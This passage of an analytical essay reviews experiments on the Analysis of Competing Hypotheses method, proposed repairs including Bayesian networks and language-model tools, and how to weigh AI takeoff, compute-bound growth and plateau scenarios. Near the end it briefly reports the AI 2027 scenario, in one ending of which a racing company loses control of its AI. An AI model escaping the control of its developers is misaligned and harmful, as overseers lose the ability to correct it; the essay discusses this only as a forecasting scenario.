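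The researchers also found evidence against ACH when they averaged people's judgments. The average of the judgments made before using ACH was more accurate than the average of those made afterwards, and the gap widened as the groups grew. A likely reason is that averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves errors that everyone shares. For example, if a procedure leads all its users to count the same clue twice, averaging their judgments won't remove that error.

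### Informants of doubtful reliability

Karvetski and Mandel designed their own experiment to meet the objection that real evidence does not come with exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel. Each participant judged six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence in each case was a background check, which rated one of these possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants. Each report came with a letter for the informant's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, following a NATO grading system.

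Before seeing the cases, participants translated these labels into numbers. On average they took "highly likely" to mean 77 per cent and "likely" to mean 68 per cent. They gave an informant with the top grades an 83 per cent chance of being right, and an informant of unknown reliability whose claim was "possibly true" a 44 per cent chance. The researchers put each person's own numbers into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the probabilities the person gave in each case. This let them test people's reasoning without knowing the truth about any suspect.

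The five tests of coherence came out as follows:

- People usually recommended the classification they had just called more probable, but only in 74 per cent of cases. ACH made no significant difference.
- Some cases were mirror images of others, with the gang member and the street artist swapped. The answers to matching cases should have been the same, but they differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 points without it. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance.
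- The two probabilities added up to between 113 and 121 per cent on average, and to more when the evidence was stronger. ACH made no significant difference.
- People agreed with Bayes' theorem about the likelier hypothesis in 65 per cent of cases. Their probabilities were too cautious, lying only 13 points from even odds on average when their own numbers justified 33. ACH made no significant difference to the agreement.
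- ACH users gave better ratings to the hypothesis that a piece of evidence named, even when they had said that such evidence was no better than a coin toss. The effect on their ratings was about a third of the effect of perfectly reliable evidence.

Only ACH users filled in a matrix, so the last test can't show whether the comparison group would have made the same mistake, but it does show that the matrix didn't prevent it. The ACH users' caution matters because Heuer expected the method to make people less sure of their conclusions, and these users were already much less sure than their own reading of the evidence justified.

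This experiment had more than four times as many people as the British one, so it would probably have detected a fairly large benefit. But its participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from a single overview slide and the instructions in the exercise. The experiment also supplied the two hypotheses and measured coherence rather than accuracy.

### The verdict and the defence

A critical review that Mandel co-wrote in 2024 covered seven articles describing six experiments on ACH, including these three. It concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help. The review advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory in training or at work. Mandel had helped to run three of the six experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The other three, including Whitesmith's and the one with law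 students, also found no clear overall benefit. No new experiment on ACH's accuracy seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The experiments give stronger evidence that ACH has little benefit than that it does harm. ACH users were less coherent in two experiments and slightly less reliable in the third, but the measured differences in individual accuracy were small or could have been due to chance. Overall, ACH seems to take extra time and produce answers about as good as those people reach without it.

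Stephen Coulthart came to the opposite conclusion in 2017, when he reviewed twelve structured techniques and rated the evidence for ACH as highly credible. Mandel and his co-authors replied that the studies available by then were small and their findings mixed, since the MITRE experiment had found less bias only among people who were not analysts. Coulthart's review also predates the three experiments described here. Supporters of structured techniques are responding to a real problem, the poor accuracy of unaided judgment. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a thesis on twelve such techniques, opens by citing Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that even the best analysts are right less than 35 per cent of the time. An imperfect method may therefore seem better than none, but Mandel and Tetlock think this is probably wrong, and in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security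 Intelligence* they call for rigorous trials before agencies adopt a technique.

The defenders' better argument is that the test problems were artificial. Dhami and colleagues accept that real analysts rarely get a complete list of hypotheses and precise figures, but reply that ACH should have done better on a tidy puzzle than on a messy real one, so its failure on the puzzle is a bad sign. This reply is persuasive for the scoring part of ACH, because messy evidence would not improve the rule for adding up minuses. It is less persuasive for the rest of the method. A matrix is partly a memory aid, and it may help most when an analyst has 200 reports to keep track of, rather than the puzzle's twelve clues. The puzzle also named all four tribes, so the analysts had nothing to do at step 1, which is listing the hypotheses.

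Accuracy tests do not measure the value of a written record either. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the procedure for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an audit trail showing others what they considered. A manager could use such a record to find a missing hypothesis or a doubtful assumption even if the procedure did not improve the analyst's answer. But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users gave a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Those matrices would have misled anyone trying to learn why the users chose a tribe, although a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch.

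### What carries over to AI forecasts

The tribes puzzle supplied the population shares, and ACH users did badly partly because they ignored them. AI scenarios come with no such figures, so a forecaster who leaves out priors isn't discarding a known number, but still needs a starting probability. Lacking these figures may matter more than it seems, because on the puzzle the shares alone came about as close to the right probabilities as the pooled judgments of 50 analysts did. An AI forecaster would have to get that accuracy from the clues alone.

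It may also take years or decades to learn which AI forecasts were right. Until then, forecasters can't tell from outcomes whether a matrix has helped them, and they can't use recalibration that relies on a track record of similar forecasts. But they can check at once whether their probabilities are coherent. If a forecaster gives takeoff 40 per cent, compute-bound growth 50 per cent and a plateau 30 per cent, the total is 120 per cent, and dividing each by 1.2 gives 33, 42 and 25 per cent.

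Coherent numbers can still be wrong. Karvetski and Mandel cite research that links coherence with accuracy in forecasting, but in the 2024 study of the matrix's layout, Dhami and colleagues found that coherence did not separate better performers from worse ones. Correcting the total is worthwhile because it takes little effort and fixes a definite mistake, but it does little to show which scenario is right.

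Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent can also hide a gap in the list. The tribes in the experiment were exclusive and complete, so exactly one of them had to be the answer. The forecaster invents the AI scenarios, however, and a war or a legal ban could stop progress before any of the three happens. If the list leaves this possibility out, its share of the probability goes to the other scenarios. Splitting a scenario into parts can also distort the forecast, through the unpacking effect. Dividing takeoff into a fast version and a slow one would probably raise the total probability a forecaster gives it, although nothing about the world has changed.

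Like the experiments on bias, these did not test whether ACH helps people think of better hypotheses, which may be the hardest part of forecasting AI. If the matrix made a poor list of hypotheses look complete, these experiments would not have shown the harm.

The mistakes with correlated and worthless evidence probably carry over most directly to forecasting AI, because they do not depend on known base rates or on who wrote the hypotheses. An analyst who gives each of a new model's benchmark results its own row could easily copy the ratings from one row to the next. If an anonymous post claims that a laboratory has automated its own research, and a forecaster thinks such posts are as common when the claim is false as when it is true, the post should not change the ranking of the hypotheses. The graffiti experiment suggests that many people would still rate the post as more consistent with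 takeoff because it mentions takeoff.

Averaging several forecasters' probabilities is the most promising of the tested remedies, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It helps more when their mistakes differ. Three people who read the same newsletters and rate the same company announcements may share most of their errors, which averaging would not remove. It would make more sense to ask forecasters who disagree, and to collect their probabilities before they fill in a matrix together.

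## Proposed repairs, from Bayesian networks to language models

Averaging forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters do not share, and ACH leads its users to make several of the same errors. They leave out priors, count overlapping evidence more than once and record every judgement with one of a few undefined marks. Since the mid-2000s researchers have proposed changes to the method that would remove these errors, but they have tested few of the changes on people.

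### Software for the same matrix

The simplest proposal keeps Heuer's method and moves it onto a computer, as PARC did with ACH0. Pirolli and colleagues found that the program reduced their students' workload but did not change their analysis. Students who used paper rated their confidence with their tools at 4.7 on a five-point scale, against 3.2 for those who used the program, probably because the program was new to them.

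In a parallel study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave ACH0 to six naval reservists. Each solved one case in their usual way and then another with the program. They considered more hypotheses with the program, but they all used it second, so practice may explain the difference. Some questioned its scores. Only one sorted the evidence, although sorting by diagnosticity would have shown which rows mattered. The program adds up the minuses faster but doesn't fix the flaws in the scoring rule.

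### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as a hypothesis or a news report, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The user fills in a table of probabilities for each node, and software applies Bayes' theorem to the whole diagram whenever a new fact comes in.

Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, turned an ACH matrix into a two-layer network, with hypotheses above and evidence below. In their invented example, an analyst asks whether terrorists will attack oil facilities near Abadan in Iran. One hypothesis is that they will bomb a pipeline, and one item of evidence concerns a pipeline that crosses the border. For this pair, the network replaces the matrix's plus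 with two probabilities, a 70 per cent chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing the evidence therefore multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 70, while not seeing it divides them by only about 3.3. The network also requires a prior for every hypothesis, so the analyst can't forget to supply one.

Valtorta and colleagues point out that a two-layer network cannot show that two items of evidence depend on each other once the hypothesis is known. They consider this limitation especially serious for rumours and deception, and propose adding nodes between the hypotheses and the evidence.

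An invented AI example shows how an extra node helps. Several reports claim that the pace of a laboratory's research has doubled, and all rely on the laboratory's internal measurement. The measurement has an 80 per cent chance of showing a doubling under takeoff and a 20 per cent chance under compute-bound growth. Each report has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the measurement shows a doubling and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. The table compares the odds of takeoff against compute-bound growth, starting from even odds, with and without a node for the measurement.

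| Reports seen | Odds if the analyst treats the reports as independent | Odds with a node for the shared measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 23 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

With the extra node, no number of reports can raise the odds above 4 to 1, because the reports can only confirm what the measurement showed, and knowing that result directly would give odds of 4 to 1.

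A Bayesian network needs many numbers. Three scenarios and ten yes-or-no items of evidence require 30 likelihoods as well as the priors, and an arrow from one item to another raises the second item's likelihoods from three to six. Valtorta and colleagues suggest automatic starting values to save work, but these are poor. Any cell with a plus or a minus gets the same likelihood, one divided by the number of rows, and evidence is given a 10 per cent chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false. In their seven-row matrix, the evidence therefore has a 14 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent if it is false, so even a minus starts out as slight evidence for the hypothesis. They stress that the values are provisional, and they had not tried the method in operational use.

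Other researchers have since tested network-building on people. BARD, or Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, is a web program that guides small groups through drawing a network and writing a report from it. Following the Delphi method, members first work alone, then see one another's answers anonymously and revise their own. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded it. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a test by BARD's developers that began with 256 volunteers. They randomly assigned 198 to teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office programs. Over five weeks, the participants worked through three problems, one of which centered on overlapping evidence. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and sound explanations. The BARD teams beat the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large difference.

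Some of that gain must come from working in a team. A separate experiment by the same group better isolates the program's effect, because people used it alone and still beat others who had only Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking, by 0.8 standard deviations. Neither experiment included ACH. The developers also chose problems that suited Bayesian networks, and the problems supplied every probability, so participants only had to combine them correctly. BARD's developers compare it to a calculator, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but can't correct the figures someone types in. An AI forecaster has to estimate the figures, and no experiment has tested whether a network helps with that.

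### Recording how unsure the analyst is

A +1 in a cell might come from a week's reading or from a guess, and the matrix doesn't show which. Pope and Jøsang's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (2005) lets analysts record the difference. In subjective logic, a judgement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, along with a base rate. To get a single probability, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the belief. For example, a belief of 0.7, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5 give 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 80 per cent.

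Suppose two forecasters both give a 50 per cent chance that AI agents will run most of a laboratory's experiments next year. One has studied the laboratory for years and found evidence on both sides, which she records as belief 0.5, disbelief 0.5 and no uncertainty. The other knows nothing about it and records an uncertainty of 1. A new report should change the second forecaster's estimate much more than the first's.

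Pope and Jøsang also separate evidence that is a symptom of a hypothesis from evidence that helps to cause it. Krypton gas, for example, can be a symptom of a nuclear programme. Pope and Jøsang link it to uranium enrichment, but in a nuclear programme it comes from reprocessing spent reactor fuel. An analyst who detects krypton in a Middle Eastern country may infer that the country has such a programme. But oil companies also use the gas to find pipeline leaks, so the analyst should ask how likely it would be with and without a programme.

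That question misleads when the evidence is a cause. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would treat Soviet missiles in Cuba as a grave threat. An analyst who asks how likely the warning would be if missiles were on their way will probably take it as a sign of missiles. Kennedy presumably meant to deter the Soviet Union, so the warning should have made missiles less likely. When the evidence is a cause, Pope and Jøsang advise asking how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. Their program converts the answers to both questions into a common form.

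This distinction explains why E6 in the Iraqi matrix, the assumption about Saddam's loss of face, fitted the likelihood reading badly. Fear of losing face would be a cause of retaliation, not a symptom of it. Evidence in AI forecasting includes both causes, such as a chip shortage, and symptoms, such as a benchmark score.

Their advice on priors is weaker. For events that can happen only once, they strongly discourage anything but equal base rates. They say an analyst with reasons for unequal rates should enter those reasons as evidence, where others can see them and nobody counts them twice. But with equal base rates, the probability of an outcome depends on how the analyst divides up the hypotheses. Takeoff, compute-bound growth and a plateau would start at 33 per cent each. If the analyst splits takeoff into a fast and a slow version, every hypothesis starts at 25 per cent, and takeoff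 as a whole rises to 50 per cent.

The calculations are too laborious to do by hand, so Pope and Jøsang's team built a program for them called ShEBA. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* takes a similar approach, using a related theory of belief to represent uncertainty about the weight of each item of evidence. There seems to be no published trial of whether either method improves analysts' judgements.

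### Argument maps

Tim van Gelder, an Australian specialist in argument mapping, thinks the matrix is the wrong structure. On his blog, he promotes an alternative he calls hypothesis mapping. The analyst puts the hypotheses at the top of a diagram and the reasons and objections beneath them, each with its own reasons and objections below.

One of his complaints about ACH is that it requires so many judgements, 60 for twenty items of evidence and three hypotheses, and that many of them barely affect the result. Another is that evidence is hardly ever consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis by itself. A delay in building data centres, for example, counts against takeoff only if we assume that AI cannot speed up its own development on the chips it already has. A map can include that assumption, as well as any dispute about whether the delay is real, but the matrix has no place for either.

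Maps can also be formal enough for a computer to evaluate, as in Dstl's version of the Iraqi matrix. Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, uses such maps to work out what an analyst should find out next. The rule is that a claim stands if nothing attacks it, or if claims that stand defeat everything that attacks it. Applied to AI, one of his small examples might run like this:

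- Claim 1: outside auditors have confirmed the published figures on AI progress.
- Claim 2: the published figures are unreliable. Claim 1 attacks it.
- Claim 3: progress has only kept pace with the supply of chips. Claim 2 attacks it.
- Claim 4: a takeoff is under way. Claims 2 and 3 attack it.

Nothing attacks the auditors' claim, so it stands and defeats the claim that the figures are unreliable. The claim about chips then stands, and the takeoff claim falls. If someone adds that laboratories are keeping their fastest systems secret, this defeats the claim about chips, and the takeoff claim stands. Robinson would give the secrecy claim a high value because it reverses the conclusion. He rejects measures that reward evidence for a chosen conclusion because they build in confirmation bias. His approach would suit Heuer's step 8, since a claim that could reverse the conclusion makes a good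 milestone.

The example also shows a weakness that Niemoczynski objected to in ACH: takeoff stands although nobody has offered any evidence for it. Robinson includes a version with probabilities on the arguments and attacks, but his calculations assume these are independent, so overlapping evidence is again a problem. He demonstrates the method on a maritime intelligence problem but does not test it with analysts.

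### Training with frequency trees

It may be easier to change how analysts think about probability than to change the matrix. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught analysts to replace percentages with counts of imaginary cases. His example is a well-known problem in which 1 per cent of women at a routine breast cancer screening have the disease, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who do not. An earlier researcher gave this problem to 100 physicians, and 95 overestimated the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer by a factor of about ten.

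A frequency tree starts with 1,000 women and splits them into 10 with cancer and 990 without. Eight of the 10 women with cancer test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or nearly 8 per cent. The base rate is the first branch of the tree, so it is hard to leave out.

Mandel gave 43 analysts in military intelligence training a set of such problems, briefly taught them with these trees, and then gave them a comparable set. Afterwards their probabilities were closer to those given by Bayes' theorem, and their sums were closer to 100 per cent. The share of analysts who always chose the category they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 per cent.

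Mandel had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, and he tested the analysts immediately after the lesson. Earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer suggest that the effect can last. After a single session of one to two hours, people who had learned with frequency pictures did as well five weeks or even three months later as they had that day, while those who had learned the formula forgot much of it. All these problems supplied exact figures, which AI forecasters lack, but the training addresses two of the errors that ACH does not, neglecting base rates and confusing likelihoods with posteriors. For the time it takes, the training has better evidence behind it than ACH.

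### Language models that fill the matrix

Most of these repairs require more judgements than Heuer's matrix does, and people tire. A language model can make dozens of small judgements for a few cents. Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, designed a system called EMR-ACH to exploit this. It takes a question, a fixed list of possible answers and a stock of news articles, and proceeds as follows:

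1. For each pair of hypotheses, the model proposes indicators, meaning observable signs that would help tell the two apart. With three hypotheses, it proposes nine.
2. The model rates how strongly each indicator implies or counts against each hypothesis, on a five-step scale from +1 to -1.
3. A search program finds ten relevant articles.
4. The model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each article shows each indicator.
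5. The program multiplies the two ratings, weights the result by the indicator's diagnosticity, adds everything up and picks the hypothesis with the highest score.

Separating steps 2 and 4 is the best idea in the design. In Heuer's matrix, a single mark covers both whether something happened and what it would mean if it had. In EMR-ACH, the model assesses what a sign would mean before processing the news, which makes it harder to reinterpret the sign to fit a favoured hypothesis.

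Diagnosticity here is the variance of an indicator's ratings across the hypotheses. The ratings below are invented.

| Indicator | Takeoff | Compute-bound growth | Plateau | Weight (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up without new chips | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0.89 |
| A new model beats its predecessor | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.06 |

Suppose the articles' ratings add up to 0.5 for the first indicator and 1.8 for the second. Takeoff scores 0.89 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.06 × 1.8 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The second indicator is much less diagnostic, so it supplies only a tenth of that score despite its higher total. Compute-bound growth and a plateau both score about -0.4.

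The weighting may go too far, however. Halving every rating in a row cuts the row's variance to a quarter, so its effect on the ranking falls to an eighth. Eight weak signs then count as much as one sign twice as strong, and Bayes' theorem does not justify so steep a discount. The system also leaves out priors and counts ten articles about one event as ten pieces of evidence. It outputs a single choice without probabilities, so a forecaster could not tell whether the winner was barely ahead. It does improve on Heuer's rule by adding up favourable evidence too.

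Nobody knows yet whether EMR-ACH works. Aperstein and colleagues already explained why the method succeeds in their draft of May 2026, but every table of results was still empty. They also cite the British trial with 50 analysts as evidence that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, which is not what that trial found. In a pilot on 79 prediction-market questions, simple prompts did no better than always giving the more common answer, which is right about 83 per cent of the time. This result indicates how hard the questions are, not how well EMR-ACH performs.

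Aperstein and colleagues plan to report their main results on questions where the outcome was unexpected. A program that always predicted a surprise would get all of those right, so the results on the other questions will matter just as much. The planned tests use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that is far weaker than current ones.

### Measured effects on language models

Two studies from 2026 do have results. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) gave ten language models murder mysteries and asked them to pick the culprit from the suspects. Their framework, PRISM, uses techniques from criminal investigation and intelligence analysis. It beat general-purpose prompting strategies on all ten models, large and small. When they removed parts of it, they found that structuring the hypotheses accounted for 89 per cent of the improvement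 beyond what came from filtering the information. This fits the suggestion from the experiments on people that working through the rival hypotheses matters more than the scoring. But the 89 per cent figure doesn't measure how large the improvement was. The mysteries also always had the culprit among the suspects, whereas a list of hypotheses about the future of AI may leave out the one that turns out to be true.

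Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested how well language models think of hypotheses, a step that most of the experiments on people left out. They took 988 documents, such as scientific papers, accident reports and write-ups of computer failures, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models each proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like those in chess.

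The effect of the library ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was about zero, but the published ratings show that the effect varied by type of case. On financial analysis, computer failures and accidents, where models could propose several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 did better with the techniques, and the average gain across all 15 was about 25 points. On the scientific cases, where they had to propose just one, 12 did worse, and the average loss was also about 25 points. Forecasting AI is more like the first group of cases.

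Zhong and colleagues compared the whole library with no library, so the effect of ACH alone is unknown. The judge rated how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they included the true explanation, though its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that some had generated many plausible explanations and then dropped most of them from the final answer, a failure they call candidate compression.

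### Repairs that need only ordinary tools

Someone forecasting AI can get much of the benefit of BARD and ShEBA without using either. A spreadsheet can hold likelihoods instead of marks, with the priors in the top row and a formula that multiplies each column. A frequency tree does the same job on paper without a formula. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose there are 1,000 futures, of which 250 are takeoffs, 500 are compute-bound and 250 are plateaus. If an event happens in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of them respectively, that leaves 150, 150 and 25 futures. Their shares are 46, 46 and 8 per cent, the same as Bayes' theorem gave.

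A pencil sketch of the network is often enough to handle overlapping evidence. If arrows from one measurement lead to three news reports, only the measurement should get a row. Instead of using subjective logic, the forecaster can enter a low and a high likelihood in the doubtful cells and see whether the ranking changes. A notes column can hold the most useful part of an argument map, the assumption behind each strong rating. Once the matrix is full, the forecaster can also swap its rows and columns, the layout that worked best for the students Dhami and colleagues tested.

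Before the forecaster fills in the matrix, a chatbot can suggest missing hypotheses and signs that would distinguish each pair of hypotheses. The forecaster should ask for the full list to guard against candidate compression. Later, the chatbot can rate the cells without seeing the forecaster's ratings, so that the forecaster can compare the two sets and check the disagreements. No experiment has shown that this makes forecasts more accurate. Members of a group should not all consult the same model, because they would then tend to share its mistakes.

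## Takeoff, plateau and compute-bound growth as hypotheses

The hypotheses in a matrix should exclude one another and together cover every outcome. Takeoff, plateau and compute-bound growth, as people ordinarily use the terms, meet neither requirement. "Takeoff" and "plateau" describe how fast AI improves, while "compute-bound" gives the reason for its pace. If chip makers expanded output twice as fast and the pace of AI progress doubled as a result, one observer could call it a takeoff because of its speed, and another could call it compute-bound growth because of its cause. If a chip shortage cut progress to a third of its trend, they could disagree over whether to call it compute-bound growth or a plateau.

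Steady progress also does little to distinguish the hypotheses. It fits compute-bound growth while the supply of computing power grows steadily, the years before a takeoff, when AI does too little research to matter, and a world in which AI's help roughly cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their predictions differ only when research labour and computing power grow at very different rates, for instance if AI agents did the work of a million researchers while new chips arrived at the usual speed. Forecasters mostly use versions of the same economic model to argue about that situation.

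### How AI research could feed on itself

The model works in three steps:

1. Research labour and experimental compute combine into research input. Labour is the thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.
2. Research input raises software quality, meaning the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. Returns diminish, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and find the easiest improvements first.
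3. Once AI does the research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so software quality feeds back into labour.

The returns to research, r, measure how many times software quality doubles when total research input doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and experimental compute is not a constraint. If r is 1.2, one doubling of research input gives 1.2 doublings of software quality, which means 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of research input takes only twice as much research as the last, so the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4 times, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

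In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else interfered, AI progress would be ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

Those estimates measure research input by counting published papers, which is crude. For example, a count of papers on language models misses ideas that the models' designers borrowed from computer vision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also has figures for the inputs at one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates below are in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year.

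| Quantity | Growth rate | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Software quality | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

Compute made up about 67 per cent of research spending, so research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing software growth of 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

That figure comes from years when compute was nearly quadrupling annually. If AI researchers multiplied while compute stayed fixed, only the labour part of research input would grow, and doubling it would raise the total by 26 per cent. The effective return would then be 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. Multiplying the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by 0.33 would likewise reduce them to between 0.4 and 0.6. On these numbers, fully automating AI research would produce a burst of progress that faded.

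Changing the inputs changes the effective return but doesn't raise it above 1. The compute share could plausibly be from 59 to 75 per cent, which gives an effective return from 0.40 down to 0.23. If software had improved fivefold a year, as some forecasters now assume, the effective return would be 0.46. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher than an estimate based only on OpenAI's own inputs.

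Fixed compute is an artificial case, since companies keep buying chips. If compute keeps growing at a rate of 1.3 a year and AI supplies all the labour, the number of researchers grows with both software and chips. Software's growth rate g then satisfies g = 0.96 × (1.3 + 0.33g), which gives g of about 1.8. Software would improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. This future fits both the takeoff and compute-bound labels, because AI would have made research much faster, but the pace would still halve if compute growth halved.

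### Can more thinking replace more chips?

The 0.32 figure depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Two inputs are substitutes if a firm can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other, as a household can with gas and electric heating. They are complements if it can't, as with buses and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The calculation above assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, where adding labour always helps, but less than adding both labour and compute.

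Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how far AI companies shifted from people to compute as their relative prices changed. They used data on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 when compute was measured as raw computing power, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate fell to -0.10 when compute was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements, so extra researchers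 would add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results conflict because, relative to wages, raw compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As compute got cheaper, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do with a good substitute for labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. The companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, as firms do with something they can't replace.

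The data are too weak to settle which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The answer affects whether takeoff is plausible. If compute and labour are substitutes, software can take off on fixed hardware whenever r is above 1. If they are complements, it could take off only if software kept getting easier to improve, to the point that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

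### The case for compute-bound growth

Epoch AI has argued that a software-driven takeoff would stop early because AI research needs compute as well as researchers. Lacking a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research, it used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument before disputing it. In this reconstruction, with compute fixed and an elasticity of about 0.7, software progress could never exceed about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company added. Elasticities from other studies of the economy would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

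Forethought, a research organisation, has several replies:

- The economic studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands.
- They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster.
- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.
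- Over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near the frontier than it once could. Software progress does not seem to have slowed down.

The last reply is the most persuasive because it uses evidence from AI itself. Sceptics can answer that some improvements only work, or only become worth having, at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls these scale-dependent innovations and argues that they may make it hard to improve software quickly without also training bigger models. But Epoch also finds that earlier studies underestimated software progress, which makes a takeoff more likely, so it considers the net effect unclear. Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software quality, could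 grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Chip supply may not be the only limit on growth. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell argues that a company also needs ways to divide work among its researchers and combine the results. This has seldom been the main limit on technology, because research workforces grew slowly enough for organisation to keep up. If AI multiplied the workforce in a few months, organisation might not keep up. Progress would then be limited by organisation rather than by labour or chips, so it would not be compute-bound.

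### The case for a takeoff

The best-known takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and within about a year is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains its two endings in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In one, the leading company keeps racing and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down for a few months and keeps control. Both endings follow a takeoff, so they belong in the same column of a matrix about the pace of progress.

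The group has since replaced the forecast behind the story with a larger model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. In the fastest simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In others, this acceleration fades, and superintelligence is delayed until more compute is available.

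The AI Futures Project added a simpler method in August 2026, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's forecasting, put uplift at 2, estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. This agrees with his earlier median of mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

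In the December 2025 forecast, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. In the AXRP interview, his median gap was two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. Even for people who take a takeoff very seriously, then, superintelligence by the end of 2028 is less likely than not. The takeoff column for that period therefore has to represent the hypothesis that the acceleration has started, not that it has finished.

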